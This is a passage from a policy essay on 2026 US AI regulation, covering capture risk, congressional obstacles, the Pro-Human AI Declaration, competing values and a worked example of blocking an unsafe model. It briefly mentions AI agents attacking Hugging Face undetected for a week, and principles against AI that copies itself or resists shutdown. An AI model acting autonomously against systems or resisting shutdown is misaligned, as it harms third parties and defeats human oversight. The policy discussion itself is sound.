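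Licensing would create a higher barrier, because a newcomer with one model would earn nothing while waiting for approval, but an established company could keep selling its older models. Schiff's bill does this most clearly. The companies did not write it, though he credits them with some of his thinking. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. It was posted a day after Amodei's essay on pacing.

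Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to obtain a public charter, from Congress if the company is worth $1 billion or more and from a new authority if it is worth less. This would burden small firms more than any of the five bills would. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that her proposal would also bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. That would break up the largest companies, so no incumbent trying to shut out competitors would ask for it.

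The evidence fits the second theory much better. In California and New York, strict bills became mild after industry got involved. The best evidence about a single company is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Yet only four months earlier, Amodei had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

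Anthropic has some evidence in its favour. It acknowledged the benefits of SB 1047 when its main competitors wanted the bill defeated, and it endorsed audits in Illinois. The plan Amodei published on 30 November would give public agencies the power to block training and leave states free to pass stricter laws. Perhaps he changed his mind after the criticism in October, or perhaps the leaked draft was an opening offer to Republicans. What his lobbyists do in 2027 will be better evidence than either document. The SAFE draft contains most of what he says he wants, so Anthropic can easily show he means it by supporting that bill and opposing attempts to weaken it. Casar made roughly this point on the night the plan appeared, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, writing "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

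OpenAI has made a similar shift, opposing SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsing SB 315 in 2026. Both companies may have accepted audits because they feared something worse, such as Sanders's ban. That would still be self-interest, but it would make the rules stricter.

If companies use strict rules to crush competitors, legislators should regulate less or raise the thresholds, but if companies dilute the rules, legislators should regulate more firmly and take less of the companies' advice. The evidence favours dilution, so it supports the critics on the left who want tougher laws more than those on the right who want none.

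Capture could also happen after a law passes. MONITOR and FRONTIER both depend on independent organisations, and an auditor that a developer hires has a reason to please it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers paid them, and many of those securities later collapsed. Government evaluators avoid this conflict, but they may hope for a better-paid job at the company they inspect. A law could reduce both problems by having officials assign auditors and making evaluators wait before joining the industry.

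### What stands in the way

Even a popular bill has to get past several committees. Obernolte and Trahan divided their June draft into 11 bills because the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September, several of the bills had cleared the science committee but none had reached the House floor, and the safety bill was waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A single AI committee might speed up the process, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

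In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republicans to pass an AI law and 11 to override a veto. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but the rules for them exclude measures whose effect on spending is incidental. Congress could probably fund CAISI through a budget bill but could not create a licence that way.

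Supporters of regulation have some Republicans to negotiate with. Celeste Maloy of Utah co-sponsors the SAFE draft, and Brett Guthrie, who has chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A bill confined to a kill switch might attract more of his colleagues than any of the five in the table, but it would also do less. Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents attacking Hugging Face in July were doing until a week after the attack had ended, so nobody could have switched them off in time.

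Preemption is the hardest issue to negotiate. Many Republicans and most of the industry want one national rule. Hashim and Irwin quote Adam Thierer, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, as saying there would be no compromise without serious preemption of state laws on frontier models. But Beyer and Jacobs disliked the original FRONTIER Act because of its preemption, and the three newest bills leave stronger state laws alone. This makes the bills easier for Democrats to support, but it removes the main concession Democrats could have offered in return for Republican votes. A company that must already comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois gains little from a federal law that adds a fourth set of duties.

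Conservatives are also divided on this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, after Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned against it. Maloy also stresses that the SAFE draft leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One possible compromise is to override state laws only on frontier model testing, once the federal tests are running, and leave everything else to the states. Companies would then have a reason to want the federal tests to start soon.

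The last dispute is over how much a single bill should cover. A narrow law on catastrophic risk is easier to draft, and Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. But a narrow law would not help a parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot, and Hawley and Blackburn have made children central to their case. Adding child safety could bring in populist Republicans. Many progressives would also welcome liability provisions, but some of the companies would probably then withdraw their support.

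Congress could also pass these measures separately. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy already have a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and Trahan has another. Separate bills let a senator vote for child safety without voting for licensing. They also let Congress pass the popular measures and leave the rest in committee, and the rules on catastrophic risk are the ones the fewest voters are asking for.

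## Which human values regulation should protect

The parties bargaining over AI bills want different laws partly because they want to protect different things. In March 2026 a coalition of faith groups, unions, progressive organisations and conservative broadcasters tried to list these things together in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A list is easier to agree on than a law because nobody has to give up one item to get another.

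### What the declaration covers

Members of the coalition drafted the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The text has 33 principles (the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported 34) under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, protection for experiences such as childhood and family life, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies.

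Some of the principles could go into a statute almost unchanged. One would require a clear label on AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work. Another would ban designs that let an AI system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Others are closer to hopes, such as the principle that AI development should concentrate on "solving real problems". A court could hardly enforce that without deciding which problems are real.

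The published totals are 908 people and 313 organisations. The people include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, but also some very small firms. Several organisations appear twice in the list that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

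Signing the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits these people to little. In the organisers' own copy, from the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, also used the word "spirit" and added its own statement. Liability and competition are two of the subjects legislators find hardest, and another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that the provisions on them would need more work before they could become policy.

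The organisers also tested the principles on 1,004 likely voters. When offered two visions of AI, 80% chose the one that combined human control, dispersed power, privacy, protection for children and legal responsibility for companies, while 10% chose fast progress with few rules. Among Trump voters, 73% chose the first. But each vision covered several issues at once, so respondents never had to say how much privacy they would give up for more control.

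The declaration's preamble warns that machines could replace people in most jobs, but the principles mention work only as one of several things that AI will transform. None of the principles deals with discrimination. The AFL-CIO's statement addresses both, calling work "an essential element of human dignity" and warning of discriminatory outcomes. Many conservatives distrust official tests for bias, so some might not have signed a declaration that included a principle on discrimination.

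### Eight values

The table lists the main values at stake, including the two that the declaration neglects.

| Value | What a law would have to do | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival** | Stop systems that could kill on a vast scale or escape control | MIRI, Bengio, Amodei |
| **Collective self-government** | Leave the largest decisions about AI to elected bodies, and keep those decisions reversible | Sanders, Hawley |
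| **Dispersed power** | Prevent monopolies and bailouts, and put checks on the regulator too | AI Now Institute, Bannon |
| **Individual liberty** | Protect speech, worship and privacy from both companies and the state | Narayanan and Kapoor, Reason |
| **Meaningful work** | Give workers a say in how employers use AI | Unions, Catholic teaching |
| **Family and childhood** | Test chatbots for harm to children and restrict designs that foster dependence | Blackburn, the Institute for Family Studies |
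| **Dignity** | Stop machines from posing as people, and keep a person answerable for grave decisions | Catholic and evangelical leaders |
| **Fair treatment** | Test for discrimination and let people challenge a decision | Gebru, Bender, unions |

The best argument for putting survival first is that all the other values depend on it. That doesn't mean any reduction in the risk of extinction is worth any loss of the others. People accept a small risk of death for the sake of other values, such as when they drive to see a friend.

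Self-government is a separate value from survival, because people ruled by a kind and competent AI would be alive but not in charge. Nearly everyone in the debate endorses "human control", including the leaders of OpenAI, who want powerful systems to remain "subject to human control" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). That phrase would also cover a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, so anyone who fears that outcome has to ask for dispersed power as well.

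Accelerationists would include growth among the values to protect. As Oldenburg and Papyshev show, Andreessen treats "everything good" as "downstream of growth" and sees markets as the way people take care of strangers. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from justice for marginalised communities, and considers it legitimate to refuse to build a harmful system even when engineers could build it. Evidence about extinction risk cannot settle their disagreement, because neither position is a forecast about extinction.

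Catholic teaching covers several of these values. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the Church's 1.4 billion members. He asked for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI*. He also called for protection of workers and children, independent oversight, and an end to purely private ownership of AI data. He warned against letting AI make lethal decisions in war and condemned "new forms of slavery" in the making of technology.

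The Pope took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' right to form unions during the industrial revolution. A later Catholic principle, subsidiarity, holds that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well. This principle favours letting schools and parishes decide how they use chatbots. It also allows national or international control of a danger that no town or state could handle alone.

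The economist Daron Acemoglu, who signed the declaration, thinks moral appeals like this need more policy behind them. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that the industry makes a basic design error by building machines that imitate people instead of tools that extend what people can do. He wants antitrust enforcement, rules on autonomous weapons and public investment in such tools. A hospital might, for example, buy software that helps nurses diagnose instead of software that replaces them. Some on the right share this concern for work. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, whom Hardin quotes, wants AI to serve "the good of the American worker" as well as the family.

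More groups invoke dignity than any other value, but it is the hardest to turn into law. Signers of the *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, which opens with a verse from the Epistle of James, commit themselves to the worth of "every natural human person" and deny that intelligence gives a machine equal worth. For the AFL-CIO, dignity requires work. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying both appeal to dignity, so a judge with only that word to go on could rule either way. A legislator would do better to ban particular acts, such as programming a chatbot to claim that it is a licensed therapist.

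Other faiths have put more weight on fairness than the declaration does. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, and Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023. Inclusion and impartiality are two of its six principles.

### Where the values conflict

A regulator that can halt any frontier model in the country holds a great deal of power. Its defenders can reply that a few chief executives hold that power now, and voters cannot remove them. An official answers to Congress and the courts, and blocking a model does not let her use it. But an official whose permission a company needs can demand something in return, such as softer criticism of the president or access to customers' conversations. Governments also have police and armies, which no AI company has.

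Legislators can reduce the danger by making the regulator publish its reasons, letting a judge review them quickly, and requiring approval from two separate bodies for a long ban. But each check slows the regulator, and speed matters most in the kind of emergency that justified the power.

Monitoring creates a similar problem for privacy. Officials can measure how much computing power a customer uses without reading the customer's data. As long as only a few giant companies can train dangerous models, this has almost no effect on ordinary people's privacy. But the lowest estimate Barnett cites is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after five years to cover models with the same ability. That is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and many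 companies could afford it now.

Two of the declaration's principles conflict. People should be able to delete their personal data from AI systems, and investigators should be able to find out why a system caused harm. If a user asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen and then deletes the conversation, investigators lose the evidence. A law could require companies to keep sealed records for a fixed period and open them only with a warrant, but this would mean keeping everyone's records to catch very few people.

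If AI would have helped to cure diseases, a pause would mean more deaths from them. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by one year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the pause would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,300 (6 million divided by 8 billion). The one-tenth figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations.

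Someone who thinks a year of safety research would achieve at least that much has a strong case for the pause. She can add that societies already delay drugs for years to test them and forbid dangerous experiments on people who haven't agreed to them. The best reply is that patients haven't agreed to wait either, and that their deaths are nearly certain, while the benefit of the pause depends on researchers using the time well. Exempting medical AI would help only partly, because a model capable enough in virology to design vaccines may also be able to design a more dangerous virus.

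Countries with the most to gain from growth see the harm of delay differently. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined the AI strategies of 13 African countries and rated the emphasis on development as high in all 13 and the attention to safety as low in six. One defence of this is that a government can reasonably wait to fund safety until it has provided electricity and clinics.

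Iluobe and Selvan accept part of that argument but consider it incomplete for two reasons. First, disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached African countries, so safety cannot wait. Second, large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent, so safety is neglected partly because of lobbying. Their evidence comes from what governments say and publish, which can differ from what governments do. Still, a law written in Washington or Brussels that slowed AI everywhere would harm people who had no vote on it, and so would a disaster caused by an American company.

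This conflict is hardest to resolve when it involves future generations. Supporters of giving them weight argue that a person's suffering matters equally whether she is born in 1990 or 2190, and that people who do not yet exist cannot vote, sue or protest. Critics of longtermism object that counting so many future lives can make any present injustice look trivial. One of the declaration's principles forbids AI development that would "severely limit humanity's future options". A government can follow that rule without counting future people, and it can treat some present rights, such as a worker's right to be paid, as limits that no calculation about the future may override.

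Protecting children also reduces adults' privacy, because a company can't keep children away from a companion chatbot without checking every user's age. Parents who have lost a child after conversations with a chatbot will think this a very small sacrifice. But a gay teenager in a hostile home, or an adult with an embarrassing illness, may have good reasons to want a conversation that nobody can trace.

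### Sharing a law without sharing values

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and moral philosophies could live under the same just institutions. His answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same basic political principles for reasons that come from its own beliefs. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may support it because nobody is entitled to dictate another person's beliefs.

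Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had such a truce when they tolerated each other because neither could win decisively. To tell which kind of agreement exists on AI, you could ask whether a group would still want a rule after winning power. A conservative who wants the president to control AI by executive order could imagine a Democratic president with the same authority, and a progressive who wants a powerful new department could imagine Trump choosing its head.

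The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks law often manages with less agreement than Rawls wanted. In a 1995 article he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, although one person believes in duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein also described people agreeing on an abstraction such as equality but not on what it requires. Most of the declaration is this second kind of agreement, but a legislature needs the first kind because it votes on particular rules.

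Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They feared that quarrels between people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term dangers were weakening both groups. They proposed that the groups cooperate on specific policies without settling their deeper dispute. One of their examples is protecting public debate from manipulation by AI. The first group might want this to protect the next election, and the second because a society that cannot reason together will handle later dangers badly.

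The main objection is that such an agreement fails when people have to give a reason for their decision in a hard case. Suppose everyone votes for a law that lets officials block a model that poses an "unreasonable risk". A company then submits a model that would probably advance cancer research by several years but would also raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 10,000. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will want it blocked, and a patients' group will want it released. A judge can't decide whether the risk is unreasonable without choosing between reasons that the legislators deliberately left out.

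Sunstein's judges would reason by analogy with earlier cases, but a new agency would have none. Legislators can settle some questions in advance by naming the tests a model must pass, saying who has to prove what, and making the law expire unless Congress renews it. They can't remove the problem entirely, because even a precise threshold, such as one in 10,000, contains a judgement about how much risk a cure is worth.

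### What people conclude after deliberating

Most polls reach people before they have thought about conflicts like these. In a deliberative exercise, the organisers give participants information and opposing arguments before asking for their views.

In early 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed more than 3,600 registered voters on several AI proposals and showed them arguments for and against each. About four in five, including about three quarters of Republicans, then favoured requiring AI systems to pass a government test before organisations use them for important decisions, such as hiring or health care decisions. Roughly three quarters of all participants supported a new federal agency, compared with 56% in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, in which nearly a third had no view. The wording and samples differed, but the comparison suggests that people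 can still support an agency after hearing the case against it.

In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent five days considering whether they would prefer an AI system that made more accurate decisions or one that could explain them. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanation at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors reasoned that an explanation helps a rejected job applicant do better next time or expose a bias, while a stroke patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right.

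In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Majorities in every country accepted chatbots that behave like humans if users know they are talking to a machine. Meta has a commercial interest in that answer. The result fits the declaration's principles on labelling and honest identity, but gives little support to a ban on artificial companions for adults.

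None of these exercises asked people to weigh extinction against liberty or medical progress. Somebody will eventually have to ask them, because both the 2025 statement and the declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in", and neither includes a way to measure it. A vote in Congress, a referendum and a poll could easily produce different results. A citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen at random would have a margin of error of about eight points, so a vote of 55% to 45% would be weak evidence of what the whole public would decide. Legislators might learn more from the members' reasons than from their votes.

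### A worked example: blocking an unsafe model

The declaration's principle on independent oversight calls for a review before developers build a highly autonomous system and for "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". This goes further than a law from Congress that would let an agency block the release of an unsafe model. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 77% of voters agreed with the principle.

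A company submits a model to an agency, which has 60 days to review it. The agency's testers find that the model can guide a beginner through several steps in making a dangerous virus, and that it also proposes promising antibiotics.

Blocking the model serves survival most directly, and it serves self-government to the extent that the agency answers to elected politicians. It also limits the liberty of the company and its customers, delays the antibiotics and concentrates power in the agency. It does nothing for the warehouse worker whose job the model would take, or for the job applicant the model would wrongly reject. People who care most about those two have little reason to support the bill as it stands.

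Each group would probably try to amend it. Sanders's allies would extend the power to training and internal use, and require the company to prove the model is safe. Founders such as Amodei would limit the grounds for using the power to a short list of dangers, and insist that the rule apply to all their rivals from the same day. Libertarians would want a quick appeal to a judge and an expiry date for the whole law.

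Others would widen the grounds for regulation. Critics such as Bender and Gebru would add discrimination and the taking of people's data, and would seat outside critics on the review panel. Unions would also ask for seats, and for an assessment of the effect on jobs. Hawley would want the agency to consider what the model says to children and to answer to an elected official. Many conservatives would also forbid the agency to judge a model by its politics. Catholic leaders might ask for a named official to sign each decision and give reasons, so that a person is responsible for it.

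Some of these amendments are easy to combine. A named official, published reasons and a quick appeal would all make the agency more accountable, and people can support them without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

The 60-day limit needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it, and that rule determines whether safety or liberty takes priority when the government fails to act. If the company can release the model unless the agency objects in time, an understaffed agency will approve almost everything. If the model stays blocked until the agency approves it, understaffing amounts to a ban. One compromise is to base the default on the test results. A model that passes every listed test would be released automatically on day 61, while a model that fails one, like the model in the example, would stay blocked until the company fixes it or wins an appeal.

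The grounds for blocking are even harder to settle, because Amodei's side wants them narrow and several other groups want them broad. Legislators could reserve blocking for irreversible harms and use fines, lawsuits and recalls for the rest, but that might not keep the grounds narrow, because a child's suicide is also irreversible. Another of the declaration's principles would require chatbots to be tested for such harms before release, as drugs are. The agency could match the extent of the block to the size of the harm. It could keep a chatbot from children while still letting hospitals use the underlying model, but it would have to keep a model that helps to make pathogens from the general public altogether.

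Progressives who doubt the extinction risk might still object that their concerns get the weaker remedies. They would be right that the design ranks the harms, and that the ranking depends on believing in that risk. They might accept the design if the same bill gave victims of discrimination a right they could use at once, such as the right to challenge an automated decision.

### Protecting choice or prescribing values

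Several of these disputes are easier to resolve if a law protects people's power to choose their own values. *Human dignity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this approach. Its draft principles "do not seek to dictate tomorrow's shape", only to preserve the conditions in which people can live with dignity and make authentic choices. Iluobe and Selvan quote Pope Leo's related concern that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few".

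Rules for chatbots show the difference. A law requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine still lets a lonely widower talk to it every evening and his neighbour disapprove, whereas a ban on artificial companions for adults imposes one view of friendship on both of them. The declaration contains both kinds of principle. Its data-rights principle gives people control over their own information. Another is that AI should not "supplant" family, friendship and faith communities, and a strict law based on it would have officials judging how people spend their evenings.

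A useful test is whether people who lose a vote can still live by their own values and try to win the next one. A temporary halt to superintelligence passes fairly easily, because a later majority can lift it. Releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download may fail, because no later majority could recall it. The harder a permanent ban is to repeal, the more it fails the test.

A law that protects choice still favors some values over others. An evangelical who believes that building a superintelligence is immoral would have to accept it if scientists were satisfied and the public approved. An accelerationist who believes that delay causes deaths would have to wait while everyone else decides. Choice also requires more than the absence of a ban. A person who has lost her income to automation, or who gets all her news from a chatbot designed to flatter her, has fewer real choices than the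 law allows her. Progressives can therefore argue from the same starting point for a much broader law than libertarians would accept.

Children are the clearest exception to leaving people alone, because they cannot yet choose for themselves. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", which means adults must not close off options the child could want later, even if the child doesn't object now. The declaration's ban on stunting children's development follows this reasoning, and a libertarian could accept it. The same reasoning applies to people not yet born. They have no values for a law to enforce, but a government can forbid anyone to decide their future before they are born.
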